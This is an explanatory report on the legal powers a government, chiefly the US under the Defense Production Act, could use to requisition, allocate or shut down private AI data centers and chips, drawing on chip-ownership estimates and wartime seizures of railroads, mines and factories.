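# Legal powers to requisition private data centers and AI chips in a national emergency

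## What would it mean for a government to requisition computing power?

A government requisitions property when it compels the owner to hand over the property or its use for a public need, normally with payment. Governments have traditionally requisitioned ships, trucks, grain and factories. They could also requisition computing power, though this is a newer idea. Companies train and run AI models on specialized processors called AI chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers. Most of this capacity is privately held, so a government that suddenly needed a lot of it in a war or another emergency would have to determine what its law allowed it to take. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defense orders priority and direct scarce goods and services. Other countries have their own mobilization or emergency statutes.

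Hardware is the natural target for requisition. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Large clusters also draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The paper is about regulation, but the same reasoning applies to requisition, because a state can control access to a data center by posting guards, which would not stop an algorithm from being copied elsewhere.

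### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the fullest public figures on chip ownership, which it estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centers. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because actual performance depends on the task.

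Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the others as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

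Lawyers should use these numbers with some care, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to companies informally, without strict legal criteria, and some of the chips counted as one company's may belong partly to a joint venture or serve as a lender's collateral. The figures also go out of date quickly, since quarterly additions of new capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Counting by location rather than owner, the same newsletter reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

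Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to requisition the computing power OpenAI uses would therefore have to address most of its orders to other companies.

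A government might also not need OpenAI's chips at all. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for under 4 million. Much of the remainder ranks advertisements, recommends videos, answers search queries or serves ordinary cloud customers. These chips may be hard to locate. Epoch's list of more than 60 very large sites, operating or under construction in July 2026, covers about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed capacity, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch has not matched most of the world's AI chips to particular buildings.

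### What a cluster consists of

A cluster is a large number of AI chips, in one or more buildings, networked to work on the same job. Pilz and Heim (2023) describe the physical parts in *Compute at Scale*. Each server holds several chips, each rack holds several servers, and switches connect the racks to one another and to the internet. The supporting plant includes a substation to lower the voltage, batteries for the first minutes of a power cut, diesel generators for longer cuts, and a cooling system that uses 10 to 30% of the electricity. In a "colocation" data center, one company owns and runs this plant and houses other companies' hardware. Pilz and Heim estimate that colocation made up about 40% of the industry in 2023.

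The campus at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, shows how many parties can have a stake in one site. Lancium, a data center developer, provides the land under a ground lease, the property news outlet Bisnow reports. It supplies only the land and the power infrastructure, according to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. A second developer, Crusoe, built the buildings. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment fund Primary Digital Infrastructure own part of the project, JPMorgan lent money for it, and Oracle has taken a 15-year lease. Oracle pays for the Nvidia chips and rents them to OpenAI. It also runs the capacity, according to the data center directory Baxtel. Next door, Crusoe is working with Microsoft on two more buildings and an on-site power plant, Fortune (2026) reported, so even the electricity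 supply need not belong to a public utility.

The chips can have a more complicated owner than Oracle. The investment firm Blackstone led a $36 billion financing for chips that Anthropic leases, through a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to hold particular assets), according to the news site Forkast. An official serving an order on the owner of such chips would have to find a shell company and its lenders.

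There are three layers above the hardware, none of which can be physically carried away. The operator, the company that runs the data center day to day, has the software that assigns jobs to machines and controls who may log in. The tenant, the company that rents the computing power, has a contractual right to a certain capacity for a certain time. The third layer is the tenant's models and data, which are stored on the machines but do not belong to the machines' owner.

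What a state would get by commanding an operator depends partly on how much the operator can see of those files. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, find that cloud providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. A provider could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the job has used. It could not verify details such as the training data without access to the customer's own code and data. An operator can thus hand over the machines, or cut the customer off, without being able to hand over a working model.

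The running example is a simplified cluster. A cloud company owns and operates 100,000 AI chips. It leases the building that houses them from a second firm, the landlord, and rents all of the chips to an AI developer. The landlord holds the building and the power equipment, and the developer holds the models and data.

Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has 1.02 million H100-equivalents, uses 824 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $31.2 billion. The news site TechSpot reported Oracle's order for it as 400,000 chips at about $40 billion. A quarter of Abilene is therefore roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents and 200 megawatts, at a cost of $8 billion to $10 billion. That much computing power is a little over 1% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and about a seventh of what OpenAI was using.

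### From purchase to nationalization

The mildest way for a government to get this cluster is to buy or rent it on normal terms. The government needs no special legal power to do this, but it must offer a price the cloud company accepts and wait if the machines are in use. Even large agreements can be voluntary. In March 2026 the US Army chose private firms to build data centers on its bases under 50-year leases, as Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports.

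A rated order is like an ordinary purchase order, except that the supplier must by law accept it and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. If a cloud company had promised the capacity to a developer, it would have to give it to the government first and make the developer wait. An allocation order controls how a scarce good or service is distributed or used across a market. It might require every cloud company to reserve a fifth of its AI chips for weapons research or for hospitals, even if the government is not a customer.

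Under compulsory temporary use, the state uses particular machines for a period and then returns them, without a sale. Seizure goes further, because the state takes possession of a working business, with its staff, contracts and other customers, usually for a limited time. Nationalization is a lasting transfer of ownership of a company or industry to the state. The table shows the usual pattern for the example cluster, but national laws vary, especially on payment.

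| Form of control | Who holds title to the chips | Who runs the machines | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase on normal terms | The cloud company if the state rents; the state if it buys | The cloud company, or the state after buying | The state, at an agreed price |
| Rated order | As with a normal purchase or rental | Normally the cloud company | The buyer, under the contract |
| Allocation order | The cloud company | The cloud company | Whichever customers receive the capacity |
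| Compulsory temporary use | The cloud company | The company's staff under state direction, or the state's own people | The state, for the period of use |
| Seizure of the business | The cloud company | Usually the existing staff, under a manager who answers to the state | The business covers its running costs from revenue; the state may owe the owner compensation |
| Nationalization | The state, directly or through a company it owns | A state company or agency | The state, normally, though owners often dispute the amount |

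This order of severity is based on what the owner loses, which can differ from what the tenant loses. A rated order for all 100,000 chips would leave the cloud company with its property and a paying customer, but it would leave the developer with no cluster. If the state instead seized the cloud company and kept its contracts running, the developer might notice little. Even under nationalization, the most drastic form, the state would own neither the building nor the models, because it would only replace the cloud company as the landlord's tenant and the developer's supplier.

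### Use, denial and shutdown

A government may requisition a computing cluster to use the machines itself, to deny them to somebody else, or to shut them down. Its purpose determines what it needs to control.

Using the computing power is the most demanding aim. To run its own models, the state needs the chips, power, cooling, network, the operator's software and people who can keep them working. To run the developer's model, it also needs the model's files and very likely some of the developer's engineers. If an order covered only the cloud company, the state would gain a great deal of capacity but, unless it had its own models, would have nothing to run on it.

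Denying a tenant computing power requires much less, because the operator can close the tenant's account while the machines go on working for other customers. Heim and colleagues list restricting access in this way among the things that cloud providers could do for a regulator. A state at war with the host state, the country where the data center stands, can also attack the data center itself. In March 2026, drones hit three facilities of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to DefenseScoop, this was probably the first publicly confirmed case of a very large US-run data center coming under attack in combat.

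A shutdown stops everyone, including the state, from using the machines. A government might want that if it believed that a training run, or a model already in operation, was dangerous. It would need only control of the electricity or an operator who obeyed. But shutting down one cluster stops only the copies of a model that run there. If the developer keeps the same model on rented chips elsewhere, the state has to find those too, because models can be copied while chips stay in one place, a contrast that Sastry and colleagues draw.

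The forms of control also differ in which aims they suit. A rated order obliges a supplier to deliver something, so it suits a government that wants to use the cluster but is awkward for one that wants it shut down, since there is nothing to deliver. An allocation order comes closer to denial, because a rule about who gets a scarce service can in principle give some customers none. Taking possession of the site would serve all three aims, but it would also make the state responsible for a very complicated machine.

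### Has any state done it?

No state appears to have requisitioned a commercial AI cluster as of early December 2026, but a requisition could have happened without becoming public. A seizure or nationalization would be difficult to keep quiet, but a rated order can look from outside like any other government contract, and a state might classify an order for military work. The closest public events are the Army's leases, which the companies entered freely, and the drone strikes, which involved no legal process. Evidence on how compulsion works in practice has to come from other industries, where governments have taken over railways, steel mills and factories.

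## How did governments take over private industry in past wars?

During the two world wars, governments controlled private industry mainly in two ways. They told whole industries what to make and who should get it, while leaving firms with their owners, or they took physical possession of particular businesses. The War Production Board, the agency that directed US industrial output in the Second World War, ordered a stop to civilian car production in early 1942 without occupying the car plants. President Franklin Roosevelt also seized dozens of businesses during the war, but mostly to end labor disputes, and the businesses generally went on making the same products.

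Most of the US dates below come from a list of presidential seizures since the Civil War that Justice Felix Frankfurter appended to his opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. The legal website Justia reproduces the list.

| Property | Taken | Legal basis | Who ran it | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio stations | April 1917 | Radio Act of 1912 | The Navy | About 1 March 1920 |
| US railroads | 28 December 1917 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Railroad executives, working for a federal agency | 1 March 1920 |
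| US telephone and telegraph lines | Summer 1918 | Joint resolution of Congress, July 1918 | Company staff under the Post Office | 31 July 1919 |
| Britain's main railways | 1 September 1939 | Defence regulations under the 1939 emergency act | A committee of the companies' senior managers | Never; the state nationalized them on 1 January 1948 |
| North American Aviation, California | 9 June 1941 | No statute cited | Company managers under the Army | 2 July 1941 |
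| US coal mines, first seizure | 2 May 1943 | No statute cited | Company managers under the Interior Department | 12 October 1943 |
| US coal mines, second seizure | 1 November 1943 | War Labor Disputes Act | As before | 21 June 1944 |
| Montgomery Ward, first seizure | 25 April 1944 | No statute cited in the order | The Commerce Department | 9 May 1944 |
| Montgomery Ward, second seizure | Late December 1944 | War Labor Disputes Act and the 1940 draft law | The Army | 18 October 1945 |

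### Radio, railroads and telephones in the First World War

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and close the others. The Radio Act of 1912 already allowed the president to do both in wartime if the government paid just compensation. Navy operators replaced civilian ones at the commercial stations, and amateurs had to shut down. The other takeovers in the table were meant to keep a service or factory running, but this one was meant to silence part of an industry as well as use the rest.

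The government took over the railroads next. By the end of 1917 they were so congested that coal for heating and for ships was stuck hundreds of miles from the coast, according to EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act*. Wilson used a 1916 law that let him take transport systems in time of war, and put William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, in charge. In *Report to the President*, McAdoo (1918) counted 2,905 companies with about 397,000 miles of track and 1.7 million employees. He reported that the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded freight cars than normal when he took over, and that the excess was gone by September 1918. McAdoo was describing his own work, and an unusually severe winter had ended in the meantime, so federal control may not fully explain the improvement.

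McAdoo divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railroad executive, rather than a civil servant, in charge of each. These executives and the managers below them had to give up any position as an officer or director of a railroad company. Other executives stayed with the companies to look after shareholders and creditors. The highest salaries fell from $100,000 a year to between $40,000 and $50,000, but McAdoo argued that pay had to stay high enough to keep able people in the industry after the war.

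Under federal control, officials routed railroad freight without regard to who owned the track, cut duplicate passenger trains and merged competing ticket offices. By taking physical possession, the government could therefore reorganize an industry, at least where the problem was that separate companies would not pool their resources.

The government took longer to arrange the railroads' finances than to take them over. In March 1918 Congress promised each railroad company its average net operating income for the three years to June 1917, as Financial History (2024) describes. Congress also approved a $500 million working fund that month, and McAdoo complained that all his plans had been tentative until then. In September, eight months after the takeover, he was still negotiating the contract with the companies.

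In July 1918 Congress passed a joint resolution allowing President Wilson to take over telegraph, telephone, marine cable and radio systems. He put the Post Office in charge of the telegraph and telephone companies, whose employees kept running them. Frankfurter's list gives labor trouble as the reason for the telegraph seizure and the end of discrimination against union members as its main result.

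The War Department also took a small number of factories. It seized two manufacturers, Mosler Safe and Federal Enameling & Stamping, because they had failed to fill compulsory government orders. In other cases, it requisitioned property for another company to use. A cartridge manufacturer received the property of a carpet company in Lowell, Massachusetts, and the arms maker Remington received that of three companies in Hoboken, New Jersey. The government changed what the Lowell and Hoboken sites produced by bringing in companies that already knew the new work.

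### How the War Production Board stopped car production

Before the Second World War, American factories made cars, household appliances and toys, according to the Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production*. Roosevelt set up the War Production Board in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. One of the first things the board did was ban the production of passenger cars for civilians, and the last ones left the assembly lines in February.

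The board used "limitation orders" to cap or prohibit the manufacture of a product. A car company that could no longer sell cars had idle buildings, machines and workers, and the armed forces were offering contracts, so it had a strong reason to convert without the government seizing its plants. The board also controlled materials. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, phased in during 1943, it divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum among the military services and other government claimants. Each passed its share to its contractors, who passed part of it to their suppliers. A manufacturer without an allotment could not buy the metal at any price.

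The legal basis was a series of wartime statutes, most importantly the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which let the president allocate materials and facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) traces the Defense Production Act to the First and Second War Powers Acts, and its allocation power to the controlled materials programs. Allocation orders under the Act therefore derive from the method the government used to end civilian car production.

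Military spending rose from 1.6% of GDP in 1940 to 32.2% in 1943, according to Socialist Project's *System Change, Class War, and the WW2 Economic Conversion Experience*. The board's orders explain only part of this change. Roosevelt had brought in William Knudsen of General Motors to lead the manufacturing effort in May 1940, when some industries were reluctant to convert, according to EBSCO's *Roosevelt Uses Business Leaders for World War II Planning*. The government had also begun paying for factories well before it banned car production. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history, attributes aircraft production largely to new capacity built in 1940 and 1941, before the United States was at war.

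Conversion was also slow. In January 1942 General Motors formed a division to build Navy planes in five eastern plants that had made cars and car parts. Although Grumman had designed the aircraft and was already producing them, the division's first fighter did not fly until the end of August, and large-scale production did not begin until 1943.

### Why Roosevelt seized businesses

Frankfurter lists 59 seizures, 51 in labor disputes between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945 and eight for other reasons. Other totals vary with the period covered and with how the author counts an order covering many mines or mills. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) puts the wartime labor seizures at more than four dozen. Blackman's book on presidential seizures in labor disputes lists 71.

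Roosevelt's early seizures had a weak legal basis. His orders for the eight seizures over labor disputes before late June 1943 cited no particular statute. The three orders from 1941 referred to the companies' government contracts and to federal property inside the plants. *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official Army history, traces the authority for the 1941 seizures to the draft law of 1940, which let the president take over a plant if its owner refused to fill government orders first.

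Congress provided a more suitable power in June 1943 with the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith–Connally Act. The president could take a plant, mine or facility if he found that a labor dispute had interrupted its work, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort and that seizure was necessary to keep it operating. He had to return it within 60 days after it regained its productive efficiency. Wages and working conditions stayed the same unless the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, changed them.

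The government seized coal mines both before and after this law passed. Miners stopped work in late April 1943, and the Interior Department took over the mines on 2 May. Miners struck twice more in June, while the government held the mines. It returned them in October and took them back on 1 November after another stoppage. Roosevelt (1943) announced that the Interior secretary could sign contracts with the miners' representatives for the period of government operation, subject to the board's approval.

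The government also used seizure against employers. In August 1942 the Army took over the S. A. Woods Company of Boston, which was making shells at full capacity, to enforce a War Labor Board order on its union contract that the company had rejected. By late 1943 the government was also seizing businesses of little military value. The Army took over leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, some of whose leather went into pocketbooks, to uphold the government's rule against wartime strikes. An Army labor official wrote in a private memo that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such".

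The most famous case was Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to extend a union contract as the board had ordered, and the workers struck. Roosevelt had the Commerce Department seize the company's Chicago properties in April 1944. Two days later Avery refused to leave his office, and two soldiers carried him out. A photograph of this ran on front pages across the country, and in a Gallup poll about 60% of Americans called the seizure a mistake. The government left within two weeks. According to Waxman and Weitzman, the seizure had achieved little, partly because Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone.

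After a strike in Detroit that December, the Army took Montgomery Ward properties in nine cities. This time it removed the company's records and dismissed store managers. A district court held the seizure unlawful, but an appeals court reversed in June 1945, reading "production" in the War Labor Disputes Act to include handling and transporting goods. The war ended before the Supreme Court could decide the case, and the courts dismissed it as moot.

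Seizures varied widely in length. The government held Cleveland's electricity company for two days in January 1945 but kept the Toledo, Peoria & Western Railroad for three and a half years. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* judges seizure "an unqualified success" as a way of maintaining production. That seems too generous if it includes seizures by other agencies, given the coal strikes of June 1943. The book's claim that seizure enforced labor policy only while the government was in control is better supported.

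### Britain's emergency acts

Two short acts gave British ministers power over output, property and eventually people. Parliament passed the first, the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, on 24 August 1939, a week before Germany invaded Poland. It let the government make "defence regulations" without a new act each time, including regulations to take possession or control of any property or business.

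In the main set, the Defence (General) Regulations 1939, regulation 51 covered taking possession of land and buildings, and regulation 53 covered requisitioning ships, vehicles and other movable property. Regulation 55 let ministers direct or prohibit the production, distribution and use of goods, much as the War Production Board later did in the United States. A separate 1939 act set the rules for compensation.

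The government took control of the main railways on 1 September 1939 and ran them through a committee of the companies' own senior managers. It was harsher with Short Brothers, an aircraft manufacturer whose output had disappointed ministers. In 1943 it compulsorily acquired the company's shares under another regulation and changed the management.

In May 1940, with German troops at the English Channel, Parliament passed a second Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. It allowed regulations requiring people to put themselves and their services, as well as their property, at the disposal of the Crown. The minister of labour could then direct people to particular jobs. US officials wanted a similar law, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, campaigned for one, but Congress never enacted it.

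### How well the comparison fits a computing cluster

Managers usually kept their jobs when the Army seized a plant. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* reports that in most seizures the company cooperated and ran the plant as the Army's agent. In one seizure order, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to let the existing management continue its functions "to the maximum degree possible". The Army mainly wanted to keep the plant working, and the managers already knew how to run it.

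Managers were more likely to be replaced when they were the cause of the problem. Most of the eight seizures outside labor disputes followed complaints about inefficiency, late deliveries or high costs, and the Navy commonly sent its own representatives to run or supervise the plant. It gave a Los Angeles shipyard to another contractor. The Army replaced the management of S. A. Woods with the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, but it took more than a month to decide and never used the method again. At Air Associates, an aircraft parts company that the Army held for two months in late 1941, the directors replaced the management at the War Department's urging. The company fell behind on production within three months of getting its plant back and recovered only when the old managers returned. Its finances were also weak, so the change of managers may not have been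 the only cause.

The cloud company in the running example, with its 100,000 AI chips, would therefore probably keep its staff if it obeyed. If it refused, the government would need a substitute with more relevant experience than a maker of cotton machinery. Most companies with that experience are the cloud company's competitors, and they might have their own reasons for accepting or refusing. The cloud company might also interfere after a seizure. Avery could undermine one by telephone from outside the building, using only his authority over his employees, and a cluster's operator may also be able to control the machines remotely.

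The labor seizures are a weaker guide to what a government could do with a cluster after seizing it. Officials took coal mines to keep them producing coal and aircraft plants to keep them producing aircraft. The equivalent would be to seize a cloud company during a strike and keep serving the same AI developer. Evicting the developer to run the government's own models would change the cluster's use, and the Hoboken requisitions and the car plants are closer precedents for that.

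The months General Motors needed are probably a poor guide to how long it would take to redirect computing. A car plant had to install new tools and retrain its workers before it could make fighters. AI chips can already run many kinds of work, so switching them to another job is largely a matter of software, data and access. The railroads of 1918 are a better comparison in this respect, because a train could carry Army supplies instead of civilian freight as soon as someone with authority gave those supplies priority, although McAdoo still needed months to clear the backlog.

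The US government could seize a plant, but it had no general law for ordering civilians to work there, so it used the draft as a threat. During the North American Aviation strike, draft boards in Los Angeles began to reclassify the strikers, who had been exempt from service because of their jobs. At San Francisco machine shops in 1944, the government also withdrew gasoline rations. From December 1944, it drafted men under 38 who were not in essential jobs or had left them without permission. The Army took in more than 12,000 of these men. According to the Army's own history, it sent none of them back to war industry, and the program accomplished very little. A government that seized a cluster of AI chips under similar laws would still have to persuade the engineers to stay.

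## What can the Defense Production Act compel a cloud company to do?

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers that the War Production Board used, and neither requires a war or a declared emergency. Under section 101(a), the president can require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The president only has to consider either step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The original Act also had a title on requisitioning property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009. A company that receives a Title I order therefore keeps its property but must follow the government's instructions on how to use it.

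Congress has defined national defense to include, beyond weapons, energy production, homeland security, space, disaster preparation, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an ever-expanding reading of the term. A government could easily fit weapons research, or defending the power grid against hackers, into this definition. If it wanted to control a cluster to slow down AI development, it would probably have to argue that doing so protected homeland security or critical infrastructure.

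The Act has some limits. Section 101(a) excludes employment contracts, so an order to a cloud company cannot force engineers to stay. The president needs Congress's approval to control wages or prices. An agency cannot compel a company to help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president, or a cabinet-level official the president designates, authorizes it.

### Does the Act cover rented computing power?

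Title I and its definitions do not mention cloud computing. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), a Vanderbilt University paper, proposes that the government buy GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, to build a public cloud. Dodge argues in detail that Title I applies to the hardware because GPUs probably qualify as an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item", both defined in the Act. The government classes information technology, including cloud computing, as a critical infrastructure sector. When Congress added cyber-based systems to the Act in 2003, the Senate committee relied partly on a presidential commission that had listed computing equipment and software as critical.

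Dodge addresses buying chips, but a government in an emergency would usually want a company to keep running them. The Act's definition of "services" covers most of this, because it includes any effort "needed for or incidental to" the use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item. A critical technology includes any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense, and a critical technology item is a material that uses one. If the president designated AI, then AI chips would very likely be critical technology items, and running them for a customer would be a service. The government could also rely on the Act's definition of "facilities", which includes almost any building and the services relating to its use.

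Renting out a cluster involves human work as well as machine time, because somebody has to schedule jobs, replace failed parts and manage access. The case that the Act covers it therefore looks strong, even though a cloud company might object that "effort" means only human work. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

### How a rated order works

In March 2012, President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 divided the Title I powers among departments by type of resource. The Energy Department received the powers over energy, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services received those over health resources. The Commerce Department received the powers over all resources not assigned to another department, which would include AI chips and cloud computing. Before an agency can use the powers for a program, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine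 in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Commerce lets other departments, especially the Defense Department, place orders themselves.

The rules for these orders form the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls on AI chips, runs it. Each order is rated either DO or DX. A supplier must put DO-rated orders ahead of unrated ones, and DX-rated orders ahead of both. According to the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), a rating binds the supplier even if it interferes with existing unrated orders from other customers. The Defense Department uses DO routinely and keeps DX for its most urgent programs. It estimates that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year.

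A rated order must also include a specific delivery date, a signature and a statement that the rules apply to the supplier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) gives a supplier 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. The bureau has since amended the system in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) and again in July 2026, so a company would need to check the current periods.

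The government can demand a much faster answer if it places an order for emergency preparedness. The order must state a deadline for the answer, which can be as short as 12 hours when a hazard is imminent and six hours once it has occurred. This procedure is for protecting civilians from events such as earthquakes and attacks, so the Defense Department could not use it merely because a military program was urgent.

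A supplier has few grounds for refusing a rated order. It must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, but it must then offer the earliest date it can. A conflict with unrated work does not justify refusal. The supplier may refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if it does not supply the item or perform the service. It may also refuse if it produces the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some in that period, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold.

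The own-use exception could exempt many AI chips from rated orders. A company such as Meta could refuse an order if it had used all its chips for its own products. Google rents out some of its computing power, but it could argue that it had to accept rated orders only up to the share it had recently sold.

A supplier that needs parts or services to fill a rated order must place rated orders for them, and its own suppliers must do the same. Anyone who willfully breaks these rules faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a large cluster, so an injunction is the more serious threat. Section 706 lets the government seek one without posting a bond, and a company that defied it could be held in contempt of court.

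### The General Motors ventilator order

The best-known recent use of the power came in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 27 March 2020 President Donald Trump directed the health secretary, in a memorandum, to require General Motors to accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators. The company was already preparing to make them in Kokomo, Indiana, with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator manufacturer. On 8 April the health department announced a rated contract worth $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. General Motors had to deliver 6,132 of them by 1 June and the rest by the end of August, and it finished on time.

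Although General Motors was willing to supply the ventilators, twelve days passed between the memorandum and the contract because the two sides still had to settle the quantity, price and dates. The case is weak evidence that the government can force a company into a new line of business. General Motors had never sold ventilators, and a supplier may normally refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government would have a stronger legal position against a cloud company, which already rents out AI chips.

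### A rated order for the example cluster

Suppose the Defense Department wants to run its own models on the cloud company's 100,000 chips for six months. The company rents all of them to the AI developer under an unrated contract.

The department first needs money, because a rating does not provide any. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, six months on the cluster's 250,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.2 billion. Until 11 December 2026, the stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026) also generally bars the department from starting projects that had no funding in the previous fiscal year, so an order in early December would have to serve an existing program.

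Once the department has the money and a qualifying program, it sends the cloud company a DO-rated order stating the capacity it wants and a start date, such as 1 February. It may not ask for more capacity than the program needs, or for a date earlier than the program needs it. Under the 2019 deadlines, the company has about three weeks to answer. The company may not charge the department more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, and it cannot use its promise of the chips to the developer as a reason to refuse.

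If its standard contract forbids certain military uses, the company could still object that the department is refusing to meet the company's regular terms of sale. A similar objection is at issue in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. If the developer's contract were itself DO-rated, perhaps because the developer was doing defense work, the company would have to offer the department a later date, unless the department could justify a DX rating.

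Once the company accepts the order, the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (eCFR, 2025) requires it to divert even services already in progress for customers with unrated orders if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. Because the department has ordered capacity, the company can choose which machines provide it, unless the order specifies a single networked cluster. If the company had idle chips elsewhere, or other customers who were easier to move, the developer might lose only part of its cluster or none of it.

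The company next places rated orders for whatever it lacks, such as replacement chips, network switches or a maintenance contractor's time. It could not simply use the same rating to buy diesel for its generators, because Executive Order 13603 gives authority over energy to a different department. The company already leases its building, so the landlord would have little to do.

On 1 February the department gets the same access as a large customer would to 100,000 working chips that the cloud company's staff maintain. It would still have to supply its own models or deal separately with the developer.

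### Who pays for the broken contract?

The developer would have lost a cluster it had a contract to use and might want to sue the cloud company, but Section 707 protects the company. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company can therefore obey before a court rules on the order's validity, and is less likely to fight the order on the developer's behalf.

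Courts have interpreted the protection fairly broadly. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because military orders had priority. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court reversed the judgment in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), holding that military priorities could excuse the delay even where officials had asked for them informally. A cloud company that displaced a customer after a phone call from the Pentagon might therefore have a defense, though it would be much safer with a written order.

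The protection covers only losses that result from compliance, so the cloud company could be liable if it had enough idle chips to fill the order and evicted the developer anyway. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a suit by manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives a company a defense but no right to reimbursement, so the government would not owe the company anything under this section if a customer sued and won.

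### When would the government need an allocation order?

A rated order works badly when the government needs chips that companies use internally, or when it wants to control how a whole market uses chips. Such an order is also no use for shutting down a cluster.

The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* (2026) describes three types of allocation order, which could apply to cloud companies as follows. The examples are hypothetical.

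| Type | What the order does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place | Every large cloud company keeps 5% of its AI chips free for defense work |
| Directive | Makes a company take or stop a particular action | A company moves chips from advertising to weapons research, or stops a training run |
| Allotment | Fixes the maximum amount that may go to a specific defense use | A vaccine program may use up to 20,000 chips |

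The directive is the broadest of these. Commerce can use it to "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities", which on its face would allow an order to shut down a cluster. The department would still have to connect the shutdown to national defense. Its own policy also limits allocation to shortages, and permits these orders only if rated orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. A court might find that this policy rules out a shutdown order, because a dangerous training run is not a shortage.

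Commerce must also spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Allocation is therefore a poor way to take one company's cluster and a better way to take a little computing power from every company. According to Epoch AI, the five largest US owners held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so setting aside just under 2% of their chips would yield as much computing power as the example cluster. But those chips would be spread across many buildings, some of them abroad. They could be used to answer millions of separate queries, though they might be of little use for training one large model.

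Before acting, Commerce must write a plan that identifies the objective, the suppliers, the percentages, the duration and the likely effect on civilian customers. Companies must obey any order Commerce then issues, and may not raise prices or change terms because of it. If a company cannot comply fully, it must explain why immediately and comply as far as it can.

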